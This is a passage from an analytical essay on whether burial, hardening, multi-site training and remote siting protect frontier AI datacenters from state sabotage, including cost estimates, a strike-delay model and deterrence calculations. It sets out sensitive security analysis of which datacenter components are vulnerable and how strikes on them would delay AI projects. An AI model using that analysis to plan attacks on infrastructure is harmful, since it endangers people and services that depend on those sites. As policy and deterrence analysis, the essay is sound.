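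Moving the transformers was still worthwhile. Large transformers can take years to replace, as Hendrycks and colleagues note in a passage on cyberattacks, while crews can often repair a fallen power line in days or weeks. A site with protected transformers might lose power just as easily, but for much less time.

On-site generation could not easily keep the whole site running. Diesel generators producing a gigawatt at 40% efficiency would burn about six million liters of fuel a day, or 200 large tanker loads. They would also give off another 1.5 gigawatts of heat and need their own air intakes and exhausts. A nuclear reactor would need far less fuel, but it would roughly triple the heat the site had to remove.

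Tanks of cold water could briefly replace damaged cooling equipment. One hour of heat from a one-gigawatt site would warm about 43,000 cubic meters of water by 20 °C. A full day would require about a million cubic meters, enough to fill a cavern 100 meters long, wide and high.

Fiber-optic cables are cheaper to duplicate, and an owner can bury several along different routes. Losing all of them would stop a datacenter from serving users, but it might not stop a training run whose chips and data are all on site. The site would also need entrances for staff and replacement parts, and an attacker could block these without damaging the chips.

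Destroying the chips themselves would take much heavier weapons than drones or ordinary cruise missiles. If the halls are under tens of meters of rock, an attacker would probably need nuclear weapons or the largest penetrating bombs, such as those the United States dropped on Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow.

For a major power, burial therefore makes a datacenter much harder to destroy but only somewhat harder to interrupt. If each attack on the power lines stopped work for two weeks, a rival that wanted to delay the project by six months, Delaney's standard for effective sabotage, would have to attack about 13 times. A state might hope to get away with one limited strike, but it could hardly expect to bomb a nuclear power every two weeks without starting a war. One attack on the cooling towers might cause a longer delay, since large cooling equipment takes longer to replace, but the owner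 could keep spares underground.

Hendrycks and colleagues point out that burial also does nothing to stop insiders and little to stop hackers. They add that rivals could sabotage the project during its long construction or threaten assets unrelated to AI. These arguments against relying on a bunker are better than their estimates of its cost.

### Light hardening and deep burial

Many useful protections require no digging. Light hardening includes reinforced concrete, earth berms, netting against drones, and walls around transformers and cooling equipment. It can protect a site from fragments, small drones and nearby explosions, but not from a direct hit by a large missile.

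Some datacenters already have blast-proof windows and vehicle barriers to guard against car bombs, according to a security consultant quoted in the Semafor article *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026).

Berms are very cheap compared with what they protect. A berm 10 meters high, 3 meters wide at the top and 33 meters wide at the base contains 180 cubic meters of earth per meter of length. At an illustrative price of $20 per cubic meter, a four-kilometer berm around a site would cost about $14 million, compared with Epoch AI's projected cost of $31.2 billion for Abilene.

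Stronger buildings and protected utilities would cost more. *How Much Does It Cost To Build A Data Center?* (Loynds, 2026) reports estimates of $10 million to $20 million per megawatt for AI datacenters. These estimates must leave out most of the chips, since Abilene's projected total is about $38 million per megawatt. At Loynds's figures, the buildings, power and cooling for Abilene's 824 megawatts would cost between $8 billion and $16 billion. If light hardening, such as a berm and some spare transformers, added a tenth to that, the extra cost would be $0.8 billion to $1.6 billion, or roughly 3% to 5% of the cost of the whole project. The tenth is only an assumption, but a company that can afford Abilene could probably afford light hardening too.

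Deep burial is a much larger undertaking. The roof of a hall under 10 meters of soil has to carry nearly 20 tonnes per square meter. The owner also has to keep water out and control the humidity. Solid rock can support itself, and an existing mine saves much of the excavation. 3i Infrastructure's *Lefdal Mine Datacenter* credits the former mine with "structurally lower" capital costs.

The most specific estimates come from Larry Hall, who owns a Kansas bunker company called Survival Condo. He told Jones that a new underground datacenter hardened against nuclear attack costs more than $2,000 per square foot in the United States, about twice as much as building above ground. A shelter the size of a city block might cost $200 million, not counting energy, cooling and servers. The cheapest facility his firm has priced, an existing 54,000-square-foot bunker, cost $45 million, or about $830 per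 square foot. Hall sells bunkers, and most of his clients want something smaller than a city block, so his prices may not hold for a gigawatt datacenter.

As a rough check, Lefdal at its stated maximum would have about 6,500 square feet of floor per megawatt. A site with Abilene's power and the same density would need 5.4 million square feet, which would cost about $10.7 billion at Hall's price. A surface building would have cost half of that anyway, so burial adds about $5.4 billion, or 17% of Abilene's projected cost. Denser racks would reduce this. If burial instead doubled the cost of all the buildings, power and cooling, it would add between $8 billion and $16 billion, or up to about half of the projected cost.

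Either way, a buried Abilene datacenter would cost less than $50 billion. A buried five-gigawatt site could cost several hundred billion dollars, as Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, but at Abilene's prices a site that size would cost about $190 billion even above ground, mostly for chips.

Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. Hall estimates that an underground datacenter takes more than three years to build, versus one and a half to three above ground. That difference is smaller than three to five times, although "more than three years" sets no upper limit and he was not describing the world's largest supercomputer. Even a modest delay would set a developer back in a race. If burial adds two years, the single-site record will have grown elevenfold by then at its current pace. A developer that expects the next two years to be decisive would probably prefer an exposed datacenter now to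 a protected one later.

### What Russia and the UAE have decided

The Russian digital ministry's recommendations, which followed Ukraine's October strikes, divide important datacenters into three categories. K1 covers strategic sites whose loss would disrupt key government functions for an hour or more. K2 covers sites that support important regional or industrial systems, and K3 covers corporate sites whose loss would mainly hurt the company. The ministry has finished the recommendations and sent them to specialist organizations, according to the newspaper Kommersant. They apply to datacenters from design through operation, whoever owns them.

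The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground* (2026) reports that the recommendations call for underground or bunker construction only for strategic sites still under construction, while existing datacenters should become less visible from the air and get layers of defense. Kommersant describes underground placement as "preferable" for K1 sites and ordinary surface buildings as acceptable for the others. Protective structures should keep the server halls, cooling and power working after a blast wave or a hit by fragments. This standard is closer to light hardening than to protection against a bomb designed to penetrate rock.

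The categories depend on how a site's failure would affect the state, not on how advanced its AI is. A datacenter that runs tax or emergency services could qualify as K1, while a large training cluster might not, because the government can function for an hour without training a new model.

Rostelecom is in talks with the mining company Nornickel about building an underground datacenter together, according to Meduza's *Russian telecom giant Rostelecom to build underground data centers* (2026). Nornickel could contribute its experience of underground construction and mine safety. Sources said the underground halls could withstand drones and "certain missile strikes".

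Rostelecom treats burial as the last of three levels of protection. It would start with a backup site that holds copies of the data, then spread computing over several distant sites, and use underground sites only for the most serious threats. In mid-October, one of its senior executives called for backup datacenters for "doomsday", according to Kommersant. Experts cited by Meduza also expect the underground sites to offer customers secure backup. None of this suggests a plan to put a frontier training cluster in a nickel mine.

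The UAE plans much larger AI datacenters. The first phase of its campus, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion, one-gigawatt cluster. Two people told Reuters that construction will probably continue as planned, with some changes to protect it from air attack, according to The Straits Times. Only the later phases are likely to move to other locations.

Besides underground halls, officials are considering mountain sites for the most sensitive facilities, such as those that hold military data. Most of the country is flat desert, but the northern and eastern emirates of Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah have mountains. Reuters could not determine how the changes would affect the project's cost or schedule. Warner's *UAE infrastructure moves underground* (2026) attributes the plan to Reuters and describes it as under consideration, although the headline makes it sound like a decision.

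| Plan | Furthest along | Still only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Russian digital ministry | Approved recommendations for protecting datacenters | Underground or bunker construction for new strategic sites |
| Rostelecom | Planning underground datacenters for customers | A joint site with Nornickel |
| UAE | First gigawatt under construction, with added protection expected | Underground halls, and mountain sites for the most sensitive data |

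The UAE also shows why a very large site is hard to bury in secret. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video with a map that purported to show where Stargate UAE was being built. Its location, near an air base that hosts American troops, was not public at the time.

### Which uses suit a bunker?

The less power a task needs, the easier it is to protect underground, and storing model weights needs almost none. A developer could keep the weights of its best model on a few drives in an ordinary vault, so it would have little reason to build a mountain datacenter just to protect them. Copies elsewhere are the cheapest protection for data, as Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, told Jones. A bunker becomes more useful if the owner also worries about theft, since every extra copy gives thieves another target.

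Running a finished model is a more plausible reason to build underground. A government might want enough protected computing to keep its cyber defenses and military systems working through a war. Forty megawatts of Abilene's hardware would provide the equivalent of nearly 50,000 H100s, and an underground site of that size is well within current experience. Backup generators would burn about 240,000 liters of diesel a day, or eight tanker loads. The 43,000 cubic meters of water that could cool a gigawatt site for an hour could cool this one for about a day. People outside could use the site only if its fiber or radio links survived.

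Training the largest models is the hardest work to protect by burying a datacenter, because it needs the most power and cooling, and needs both for weeks or months. A cut power line would leave even buried chips idle until the power came back. A bunker might still be worth the expense to a government that feared it could never replace its chips, but it would be less worthwhile for one that mainly wanted to finish training before its rival.

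This could change if developers learn to train dangerous models with far fewer chips. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that AI development may one day need less computing power and less centralization. A project that needed no more than 80 megawatts could go into a mine like Lefdal with existing technology, and a rival would find it much harder to stop.

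## Does spreading computing over many sites make an AI project harder to stop?

An owner that can't bury a gigawatt of chips in one mountain could spread them over eight or ten smaller sites. A rival would then have to find and hit all of them. For training, this works only if chips hundreds of miles apart can improve the same model without sitting idle most of the time, waiting for data from other sites. Engineers have made a lot of progress on that problem, mostly for commercial reasons. Dispersal matters less if a country can quickly replace what it loses, so an attacker has to consider new construction as well as existing datacenters.

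### Why training favors a single site

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) explains that chips training a model together have to combine their results after every step, so one slow or broken chip can hold up all the others. If each of 1.2 million chips failed once a year, one would fail about every 26 seconds.

Chips wait longer for each other's results when they are farther apart. Some chips share the calculations for a single layer of the model and exchange results many times in every step. A signal takes about 11 milliseconds to travel through 700 miles of optical fiber and back, so a step with 1,000 such exchanges in sequence (an invented figure) would spend about 11 seconds on travel time alone. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes the speed of light as a key bottleneck, and the company built its Fairwater datacenters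 with two stories partly to shorten the cables between racks.

Combining the results also takes a lot of network capacity. The changes to a trillion-parameter model fill about two terabytes, as much as the model itself. Sending them over a connection of 400 gigabits a second takes 40 seconds. If the calculations in each step took 10 seconds, the chips would sit idle 80% of the time.

### How distant sites can train one model

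The usual solution is to exchange updates less often. A method called DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, gives each site a full copy of the model and its own share of the data. The sites then repeat a cycle:

1. Every site starts from the same shared model.
2. Each site trains its copy for a set number of steps without waiting for the others.
3. Each site sends in the difference between its new copy and the shared model.
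4. The system averages the differences, updates the shared model and sends it back.

The average change is

D = (1/M) × Σ (θₘ − θ)

where M is the number of sites, θ is the shared model at the start of the cycle and θₘ is site m's copy at the end. Suppose there are two sites and one parameter starts at 1.00. One site moves it to 1.10 and the other to 1.06, so D is 0.08. In the simplest version the new shared value is 1.08. DiLoCo also carries over some momentum from earlier cycles, which gives a much better model than plain averaging.

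Later versions split the model into fragments and send them in turn, which spreads the traffic evenly instead of sending it in bursts. With 24 fragments, sending the trillion-parameter model's data over the 400-gigabit connection would take less than two seconds per step, and the chips could keep computing during the transfer. Developers can also compress the updates, for example by storing each number in four bits instead of sixteen, which cuts the traffic to a quarter.

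Even with those savings, the sites originally had to keep pace with one another. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google introduced in April 2026, removes that requirement. After a short grace period, a coordinating program combines updates from whichever sites have reported, giving more weight to those that have processed more data. If a site drops out, the program excludes it until it returns and catches up.

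Spreading a training run over many sites could make an attack much less disruptive. Suppose eight equal sites are halfway through a 90-day run when a rival destroys one of them. The other seven can finish the remaining 45 days of work in about 51 days. A rival could also attack the program that coordinates the sites, but the owner could keep spare copies elsewhere because it runs on ordinary processors instead of AI chips.

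Google's engineers tested the method against simulated hardware failures rather than an attack. An attacker might destroy several sites on the same day and cut the fiber to the others. Those sites could keep training on their own, but their copies of the model would gradually diverge.

### How far multi-site training has come

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four U.S. regions. The connections between them carried only 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which existing internet links between datacenters can often provide. Training was more than 20 times faster than it would have been with conventional synchronization.

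Models trained this way performed almost as well as conventionally trained ones, averaging 64.1% on a set of benchmarks compared with 64.4%. In simulations with eight datacenters, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second of bandwidth, compared with 198 for conventional training. With 1.2 million simulated chips and frequent failures, the system spent 88% of its time on useful work. Conventional training spent 58% if it could continue on fewer chips after a failure, and 27% if it could not.

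Google's 12-billion-parameter model is small by current standards, and Microsoft describes large training jobs as involving trillions of parameters. A trillion-parameter model would produce about 83 times as much traffic as Google's, or roughly 170 to 420 gigabits a second if the schedule and the length of each step stayed the same. Developers could readily handle that much traffic, since every chip in a Fairwater datacenter has an 800-gigabit connection to the others. Bandwidth is therefore unlikely to prevent a frontier developer from using the method.

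It is less certain that model quality would hold up at that scale, though the trend is encouraging. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) found that DiLoCo could beat conventional training while cutting communication more than a hundredfold. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) says the method also becomes more effective as models grow. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) cautioned that most studies had compared how well models predict text and had seldom tested them after fine-tuning. Google's 2026 experiments partly fill this gap, because they included benchmark scores and found no harm to later stages of training. The largest models in those comparisons had 9 billion parameters.

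Microsoft has taken the more expensive approach of building very fast connections. In November 2025 it linked its Fairwater site in Wisconsin to another in Atlanta, about 700 miles away, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory*. A Microsoft manager quoted in *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* described "a network of sites supporting that one job". The company added more than 120,000 miles of fiber in a year, but *Infinite scale* doesn't give the connection's capacity or estimate how much the distance reduces efficiency. Fairwater is probably the largest system that a company has publicly described as training across distant sites. Google's experiment is much smaller but much better documented.

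Over shorter distances, companies can come closer to running two datacenters as one. WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026) advertises a system that joins datacenters 83 kilometers apart at 136 terabits a second, about 27,000 times the speed of the fastest connection in Google's test. At that rate, the two terabytes from the earlier example would take about an eighth of a second to send. One missile would not destroy both datacenters, though they might depend on the same regional power grid.

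None of these systems makes frontier training small or easy to hide. Every site in a DiLoCo run needs enough chips to train a full copy of the model. Epoch AI estimates that Fairwater Atlanta has 636 megawatts of IT power and cost $24.1 billion. Splitting New Carlisle's 1,037 megawatts evenly among eight sites would still put about 130 megawatts at each, more than three times the capacity now operating at the Lefdal mine.

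### Running models and automating research

Running a finished model is far easier to disperse than training one, because each site with its own copy can serve users without exchanging data with the others. If a rival destroyed one site, the owner could redirect that site's users to the remaining ones, although service might be slower for everyone.

Automated research falls somewhere in between. Thousands of AI agents could write code and run small experiments at different sites, exchanging little more than text and results. But a large experiment may need thousands of closely connected chips, and each new generation of the model still has to be trained.

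The boundary between training a model and running one has also become less sharp. Microsoft notes that training used to be a single large job and now includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and generating synthetic data. Generating synthetic data mostly means running a model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and developers reward the successful attempts. Scattered sites can produce these attempts and send them to a central site, which updates the model and periodically sends back a new copy.

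This is a problem for Hendrycks and Khoja, who most want to deter fully automated AI research. Much of that research would continue if a rival destroyed the largest training site. It would probably slow down, because the AI agents would have fewer chips for experiments and would wait longer for a better model. But the rival would have to destroy a large share of the country's computing to stop the research.

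### A model of strikes on computing

A quantitative model from 2026 estimates how long such a physical attack would delay the United States or China in reaching certain milestones, including superintelligence. Its author, whom Delaney mentored, has released the code.

The model starts with the "effective" computing that each milestone requires. This measure counts both hardware and software efficiency, so halving the calculations an algorithm needs has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. The model uses forecasts of chip production for the growth of the world's computing, and Epoch AI's data for how much each country has and how it is divided among sites. China starts with about 14% of the world total, which falls to 9% by the time of the attack because the author expects tighter limits on imports, smuggling and remote access. More computing also speeds up software research, so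 destroying chips slows progress in both hardware and software.

The author then removes part of a country's computing and compares the new timeline with the old one.

| Attack | What it destroys | Effect on the timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Datacenters only | 50–90% of existing computing, once | Very small |
| Chip supply only | The leading chip and packaging factories | Peak delay nearly ten times as long, but only if the attack comes early |
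| Datacenters and chip supply | Both of the above | Similar peak delay, but still effective later on |
| Sustained campaign | 90% of existing computing, chip factories, then 90% of new computing every month | Longest delay |

Overall, the author suggests thinking of strikes as a delay of roughly one to five years. For an attack in the last year before superintelligence, no scenario produced a delay of more than three years. That supports MIRI's doubts about whether sabotage can deny a state advanced AI at all.

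The number of targets would also discourage an attacker. The author expects a multiyear delay to require strikes on several dozen sites, many of which have several buildings or grid connections that the attacker would have to hit separately. A Chinese attack on the United States looks almost infeasible, because China would have more targets to hit and less ability to reach them. Attacking the factories that supply American chips would also damage China's own AI industry, which depends on many of the same chips.

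Destroying even several dozen sites may not be enough. The author assumes most computing will stay in large clusters, as it has in recent years, but destroying every site in Epoch AI's database would still leave more than half of the world's AI computing intact. American computing could be more concentrated than the world average, but destroying 90% of it would probably require attacking many sites besides the famous ones.

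The model also assumes that the defender keeps building on its original schedule, whatever the cost, which makes strikes look less effective than they might be. The author acknowledges that investors and insurers would hesitate to fund datacenters that a foreign military was bombing. A government might pay instead, but it would also be dealing with a war. The model covers only attacks on computing, so it does not estimate the effect of other attacks, such as killing researchers or wrecking the wider economy.

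### What happens when survivors pool their chips

After an attack, a government could take over the surviving computing and give it to the leading developer. In the strike model, the developer receives 90% of what is left and 90% of whatever the country builds later, and uses all of it for research. Under these assumptions, the takeover nearly cancels the delay from the combined attack on datacenters and chip supply.

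Suppose, for illustration, that the leading developer has 20% of the country's computing. Under the model's assumption that serving customers takes up 37% of a leading developer's computing, 12.6% of the national total is left for research. If an attack destroys half of the country's computing and the developer gets 90% of the rest, it will have 45% of the original total for research, more than three times as much as before. The attacker would have to destroy 86% to leave the developer no better off. If it destroyed 90%, the developer would still have 71% of its former research computing.

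Banks, hospitals and rival AI companies would lose most of the AI computing that survived the attack. A government would be more willing to impose this loss after an attack on its territory than before one, so the author thinks a limited strike, or even a blockade of Taiwan, could speed up the project it was meant to slow.

Multi-site training makes it much more realistic to pool the chips that survive an attack. These chips would differ in age and location, so a conventional training run could not easily use them together. Google's engineers combined two generations of chips in one run, with the slowest sites at least 18% behind the fastest, and matched the quality of training in which every site waited for the others. They also added sites partway through a run. In a test with a 2-billion-parameter model, temporarily quadrupling the available computing cut training time by 38%, compared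 with 20% for the conventional method. Google presents this as a way to use idle chips, but a government could also use it after an attack.

### Why new chips can matter more than existing sites

The weak effect of attacking datacenters alone follows mostly from growth. As an illustration, assume that a country's computing doubles every year and that an attack destroys 90% of it, but that construction continues on schedule. Let the total before the attack be 1. After t years the country has the surviving 0.1, plus everything it has built since, which is 2ᵗ − 1. It returns to its earlier total when

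0.1 + (2ᵗ − 1) = 1

which gives 2ᵗ = 1.9, or t = 0.93 years. The country is back where it started in about eleven months.

The attacked project would still be behind where it would have been, but the gap would matter less each year. Three years after the attack, it would have 7.1 times its original computing instead of 8 times. If it needed 8 times, it would be delayed by only about two months.

Cutting the supply of new chips has a very different effect. The next table shows the delay in months for projects of different sizes, using the same assumptions and adding two attacks. One leaves existing datacenters intact but reduces new construction to 10% of the original schedule, for example by destroying chip factories. The other combines that reduction with an attack on the datacenters.

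| Computing the project needs | 90% of datacenters destroyed | New supply cut by 90% | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as before the attack | 11 | 0 | 40 |
| Twice as much | 6 | 30 | 40 |
| Four times as much | 4 | 35 | 40 |
| Eight times as much | 2 | 38 | 40 |

If the country already has all the chips it needs, bombing chip factories achieves nothing. If it needs many more, most of the chips it needs do not exist yet, so an attacker cannot destroy them by striking datacenters. The longer delay estimates are too high because they assume that nobody repairs a factory or builds a new one. The pattern matches the strike model, in which attacks on chip supply work best early and attacks on datacenters are needed in an emergency.

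Chip production is also far more concentrated than computing. The strike model's author counts ten or fewer leading chip and packaging factories, and estimates that destroying them would probably prevent more than 90% of new computing for years. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) considers a global moratorium on new AI chips feasible because production is expensive, large-scale and fragile. Spreading American datacenters from Wisconsin to Texas does not reduce this concentration, because most of the chips in them come from factories in Taiwan.

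A rival that wants to exploit this weakness has to act early, when the evidence that a project is dangerous is still poor. By the time the project looks dangerous, its owner may have most of the chips it needs. The rival then has to attack dozens of datacenters on the territory of a nuclear power, which makes the threat hard to believe.

Still, the threat of even a temporary delay can deter. In 2025 Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind the United States. If an attack set the United States back a year without slowing China, China would take the lead, so an American government that wanted above all to be first would have a good reason to avoid provoking an attack. But the United States would probably strike back, and China's program would stall after losing fewer datacenters. Strikes look more useful for gaining time to negotiate than for delaying either country's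 development of superintelligence by decades.

### What dispersal does to a confrontation

Like mobile missiles, dispersed datacenters are hard to destroy all at once. Suppose an attacker has an 80% chance of destroying each site it attacks, independently of the others. The chance that a project loses everything then falls from 80% with one site to about 17% with eight equal sites.

The average loss is 80% of the computing in both cases. Dispersal mostly replaces the chance of losing everything or nothing with a fairly reliable slowdown, provided the surviving sites can carry on the work. It also makes the attack more expensive and more provocative. An attacking government might hope its rival would treat one explosion in Indiana as an isolated act, but it could not expect that of explosions in eight states.

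Dispersing datacenters differs from dispersing missiles because surviving missiles can be used to retaliate, while surviving datacenters allow the project that the rival fears to continue. The prospect of this may persuade the rival not to attack, but it does not reassure the rival about what the project will produce. Datacenters also cannot be moved after satellites find them, as mobile missiles can.

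Dispersal makes air defense harder. Sixty interceptors at one site could meet a large raid, but if the owner divides them among eight sites, each has only seven or eight, and an attacker can send 30 drones at any one of them. An owner with few interceptors is probably better protected by having enough sites to survive losing some than by defending them all badly.

More sites also mean more staff, fiber and copies of the model, which give spies more opportunities. A hacker who controlled one site might be able to corrupt the updates it sends to the rest. The commenter who defended MAIM under Wildeford's article argues that stealing a model is a way to maim a project, because theft narrows the gap between the rivals. If dispersal led China to steal an American model instead of bombing the datacenter that held it, the United States would lose much of its lead, but war would be less likely.

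The effect of dispersal on everyone else depends on where the work goes. The Lowy Institute's *When war reaches cloud AI becomes target* warns that concentrated infrastructure creates chokepoints for an enemy to exploit, which is a good argument for dispersal. But a developer that moves its work into ordinary cloud datacenters puts it beside banking, payments and government services. A rival that wanted to stop the project would then have a reason to attack buildings it might otherwise have ignored. Pooling has the same drawback, since a government that commandeers every surviving chip for one project makes every surviving AI datacenter part of it.

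Military planners could respond to dispersal with longer target lists. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes how Cold War governments tracked each other's aircraft, airfields, missile silos and supporting facilities, and presents similar targeting of datacenters as plausible. It also lists other methods attackers could use, including cyberattacks, supply chain disruption and stirring up local opposition to the power and water projects that datacenters need. Sites abroad would add other countries to those target lists. The Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* predicts that new datacenter hubs will change defense planning, particularly in the Indo-Pacific.

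Dispersal also makes monitoring harder, because a rival that once watched five enormous campuses might have to watch fifty smaller ones and work out which were cooperating. Wildeford and Delaney worry that advances in distributed computing could let a project develop in relative secrecy. With current methods, this is a greater concern for research and for running models than for frontier training, which still needs very large sites.

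Developers would be dispersing even if nobody threatened them. Microsoft linked its sites because large training jobs were outgrowing the power and space at any one site. Google wants to use idle chips wherever they are, including older ones, and WEKA's customers can wait years for a larger campus if they don't spread their computing over several sites. In the UAE, unusually, officials began to consider splitting up a planned campus after Iran bombed datacenters nearby.

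## Does building away from cities make an attack less harmful or more likely?

Remote siting is meant to spare cities from harm if a datacenter is attacked, a principle Hendrycks and colleagues call "city avoidance". Unlike burial, air defense and dispersal, it does little to make an AI project harder to stop.

A government that expects an attack to kill few civilians also has less reason to hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues come close to making this point when they argue against an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. They imagine the project in a desert compound, which satellites could easily watch and a rival could attack before the work was finished. This fits their advice because they want a bid for dominance to be easy to stop. Remote siting would therefore save lives and also help keep the threat of sabotage believable.

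### Why the missiles went to the Great Plains

Hendrycks and colleagues cite a nuclear precedent. They write that the superpowers deliberately put missile silos and command facilities far from major population centers.

The US Air Force took civilians into account when it sited its Minuteman missile silos, but the missiles' range determined which part of the country it chose. It first considered sites as far south as Georgia, Texas and Oklahoma. It moved north because early models fell short of their intended 5,500-mile range and had to be closer to the Soviet Union, according to the National Park Service's *Minuteman Missile Deployment and Site Selection*. The first site, around Great Falls, Montana, was attractive partly because few people lived there, and also because it had existing roads and plenty of public land. The National Park Service's *Minuteman Missiles on the Great Plains* adds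 that inland sites gave more warning of missiles launched from submarines.

The precedent is much weaker for other nuclear targets. *Civilian Casualties from Counterforce Attacks*, a 1988 analysis in Scientific American, found tanker aircraft at airports near Chicago and Phoenix, key command posts around Washington, and command bunkers encircling Moscow. Many Soviet missile fields were in the country's densely populated west. According to *The Effects of Nuclear War*, an attack on one bomber base in New York State would have put nearly 200,000 people at risk from the immediate effects alone.

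Distance wouldn't protect civilians very well from attacks on silos either. To destroy a silo, a nuclear warhead has to explode close to the ground, where it throws up radioactive debris that the wind can carry for hundreds of miles. Scientific American's *Who Would Take the Brunt of an Attack* describes a simulation of an 800-kiloton explosion at each of 450 American silos, repeated with the weather from every day of 2021. The simulated fallout killed 1.4 million people on average, and between 340,000 and 4.6 million depending on the wind. *Radioactive Fallout and Potential Fatalities from Nuclear Attacks* (Philippe and Stepanov, 2023) describes a similar danger from attacks on China's new silo fields.

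Building away from cities should work better for datacenters, because conventional weapons can destroy a surface building without producing fallout. The advantage disappears if the owner also buries the datacenter so deeply that only a nuclear weapon could reach it. A nuclear strike on a remote bunker might then kill more people than a conventional strike on an ordinary datacenter in a suburb.

Remote areas can also be dangerous because governments have already put missiles in some of them. Montana has a Minuteman missile field and a planned 7.2-gigawatt datacenter campus. Inner Mongolia has one of China's new silo fields and Huawei's Horinger datacenter. An officer watching a missile fly toward either region may not know at first whether it will hit the silos or the datacenter, even if they are hundreds of kilometers apart.

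### "No cities" and the fear of a manageable war

A related American policy tried to spare cities through the attacker's choice of targets rather than the owner's choice of site. McNamara (1962), in *The No-Cities Doctrine*, told an audience at the University of Michigan that the main objective in a nuclear war should be to destroy the enemy's forces rather than its civilians. He said the United States would keep enough weapons in reserve to destroy Soviet society, which would give Moscow "the strongest imaginable incentive" to spare American cities.

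The war plan adopted that fall aimed only 18% of American nuclear weapons at cities and industry, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Ups and Downs of Counterforce* (2005). But McNamara had turned against the doctrine by December 1963, because the Soviet Union had so many military targets that the armed services could use it to justify ever larger budgets. He also came to accept that the horror of an all-out exchange was the best way to prevent one.

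The argument returned in 1974, when Defense Secretary James Schlesinger wanted more options for limited nuclear strikes. *Counterforce Strategy* (Muskie, 1974), an entry in the Congressional Record, reproduces an article by Ted Greenwood and Michael Nacht that sets out both sides. Critics feared that leaders would find nuclear war more acceptable if it looked more manageable, and that a president in a crisis might choose a neat military plan over slow and uncertain diplomacy. Supporters replied that usable options would strengthen deterrence, because a president whose only choices were surrender and mass slaughter could not make a believable threat. Greenwood and Nacht noted that there was no empirical evidence to settle the matter.

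A threat to bomb a datacenter in the desert is more believable than a threat to bomb one in the middle of a city, and carrying out the threat is more tempting.

### What a cheaper attack does to the decision

In the earlier model of a rival's decision, if an attack has an 80% chance of success (p) and the loss at stake is 100 (L), attacking a confirmed threat averts a loss of 80 on average.

Suppose destroying a datacenter is worth 80 units to a rival. If the datacenter is beside a large city, the rival would also lose 90 from attacking it, because the deaths would bring retaliation and worldwide outrage. Attacking would leave the rival 10 worse off, so the owner can ignore a threat to attack. If moving the datacenter to the desert reduces the harm to the rival from 90 to 30, the rival would gain 50 by attacking, and the threat becomes credible. An owner that believes the threat may decide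 not to start the project.

The rival might also attack before it is sure. If q is the probability that the project is threatening and C is the cost of an attack, attacking on suspicion beats never attacking when

q > C / (pL)

At a cost of 90, the right-hand side is more than 1, so no degree of suspicion is enough. At a cost of 30, the rival needs to be only 37.5% sure, and at a cost of 10, only 12.5%.

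The rival can also wait for confirmation, which may come too late. The table is based on an assumed 50% chance that the project is threatening.

| Cost of an attack | Value of attacking a confirmed threat | Value of attacking on suspicion | What the rival does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | −10 | −50 | Never attacks |
| 60 | 20 | −20 | Attacks only after confirmation |
| 30 | 50 | 10 | Attacks early if the chance of timely confirmation is below 40% |
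| 10 | 70 | 30 | Attacks early if the chance of timely confirmation is below 86% |

The row in which an attack costs 60 is the best for MAIM, because the threat to attack a confirmed danger is credible but the rival gains nothing by attacking on suspicion. Both conditions hold whenever the cost is between qpL and pL, here 40 and 80. If remote siting brings the cost down into that range, it strengthens deterrence without encouraging attacks on suspicion. If it brings the cost below 40, the rival may attack harmless projects.

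Better information widens the safe range. If inspections showed that a project had only a 10% chance of being threatening, the range would run from 8 to 80, and a cost of 30 would no longer tempt the rival to attack early. Building in the desert is therefore much less risky if rivals can see what the datacenter is doing.

How much remote siting reduces an attacker's expected losses depends on where those losses come from. If 60 of the original 90 came from outrage over civilian deaths, a desert site could bring the total down to about 30. But if China attacked an American datacenter, most of its expected losses would probably come from the risk of war with a nuclear power, so remote siting might reduce the total only from 90 to 75. Remote siting would probably make the most difference for a country that cannot retaliate strongly, because outrage over civilian deaths may be much of what protects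 it.

Moving a datacenter away from cities could reduce the deaths in each attack but increase deaths overall, if it makes attacks and the wars they might start more likely. For example, an attack might kill 500 people in a city but 20 in the desert, and moving the datacenter to the desert might raise the yearly chance of an attack from 1% to 5%. Expected direct deaths would fall from five a year to one. But if each attack also had a 5% chance of starting a war that killed a million people, expected deaths from war would rise from 500 a year to 2,500.

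With these invented numbers, remote siting saves lives only if it also cuts the chance that an attack leads to war by about a factor of five. Hendrycks and colleagues are probably right that an attack far from a city is less likely to escalate. It is much harder to say whether the difference is large enough to offset more frequent attacks.

### Would the harm stay at the site?

A datacenter can be far from a city and still share a power grid with it. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a scale of escalating sabotage that puts strikes on a datacenter's power plants at the same level as strikes on the datacenter itself. An attacker might prefer the power plant because it is easier to damage, and the strike could black out hospitals in a city 200 miles away.

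Dedicated power plants would remove most of the danger that an attack on a datacenter's power supply would also cut off other customers. American developers are building such plants quickly to avoid waiting for a grid connection, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). A proposed 40,000-acre campus in Utah, for example, would have its own gas pipeline and nine-gigawatt power station, so an attacker could stop it without cutting off anyone else's power.

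Building a datacenter far from cities doesn't protect the people who depend on its services. Iran's strikes on Amazon's datacenters interrupted banking and payments for customers who lived far from the buildings. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warns that a strike on a datacenter with both military and civilian users can have cascading effects on civilian life. Losing a site that only trains models would mostly delay its developer. But many sites both train models and provide services, and their owners can change the mix without any change visible to satellites.

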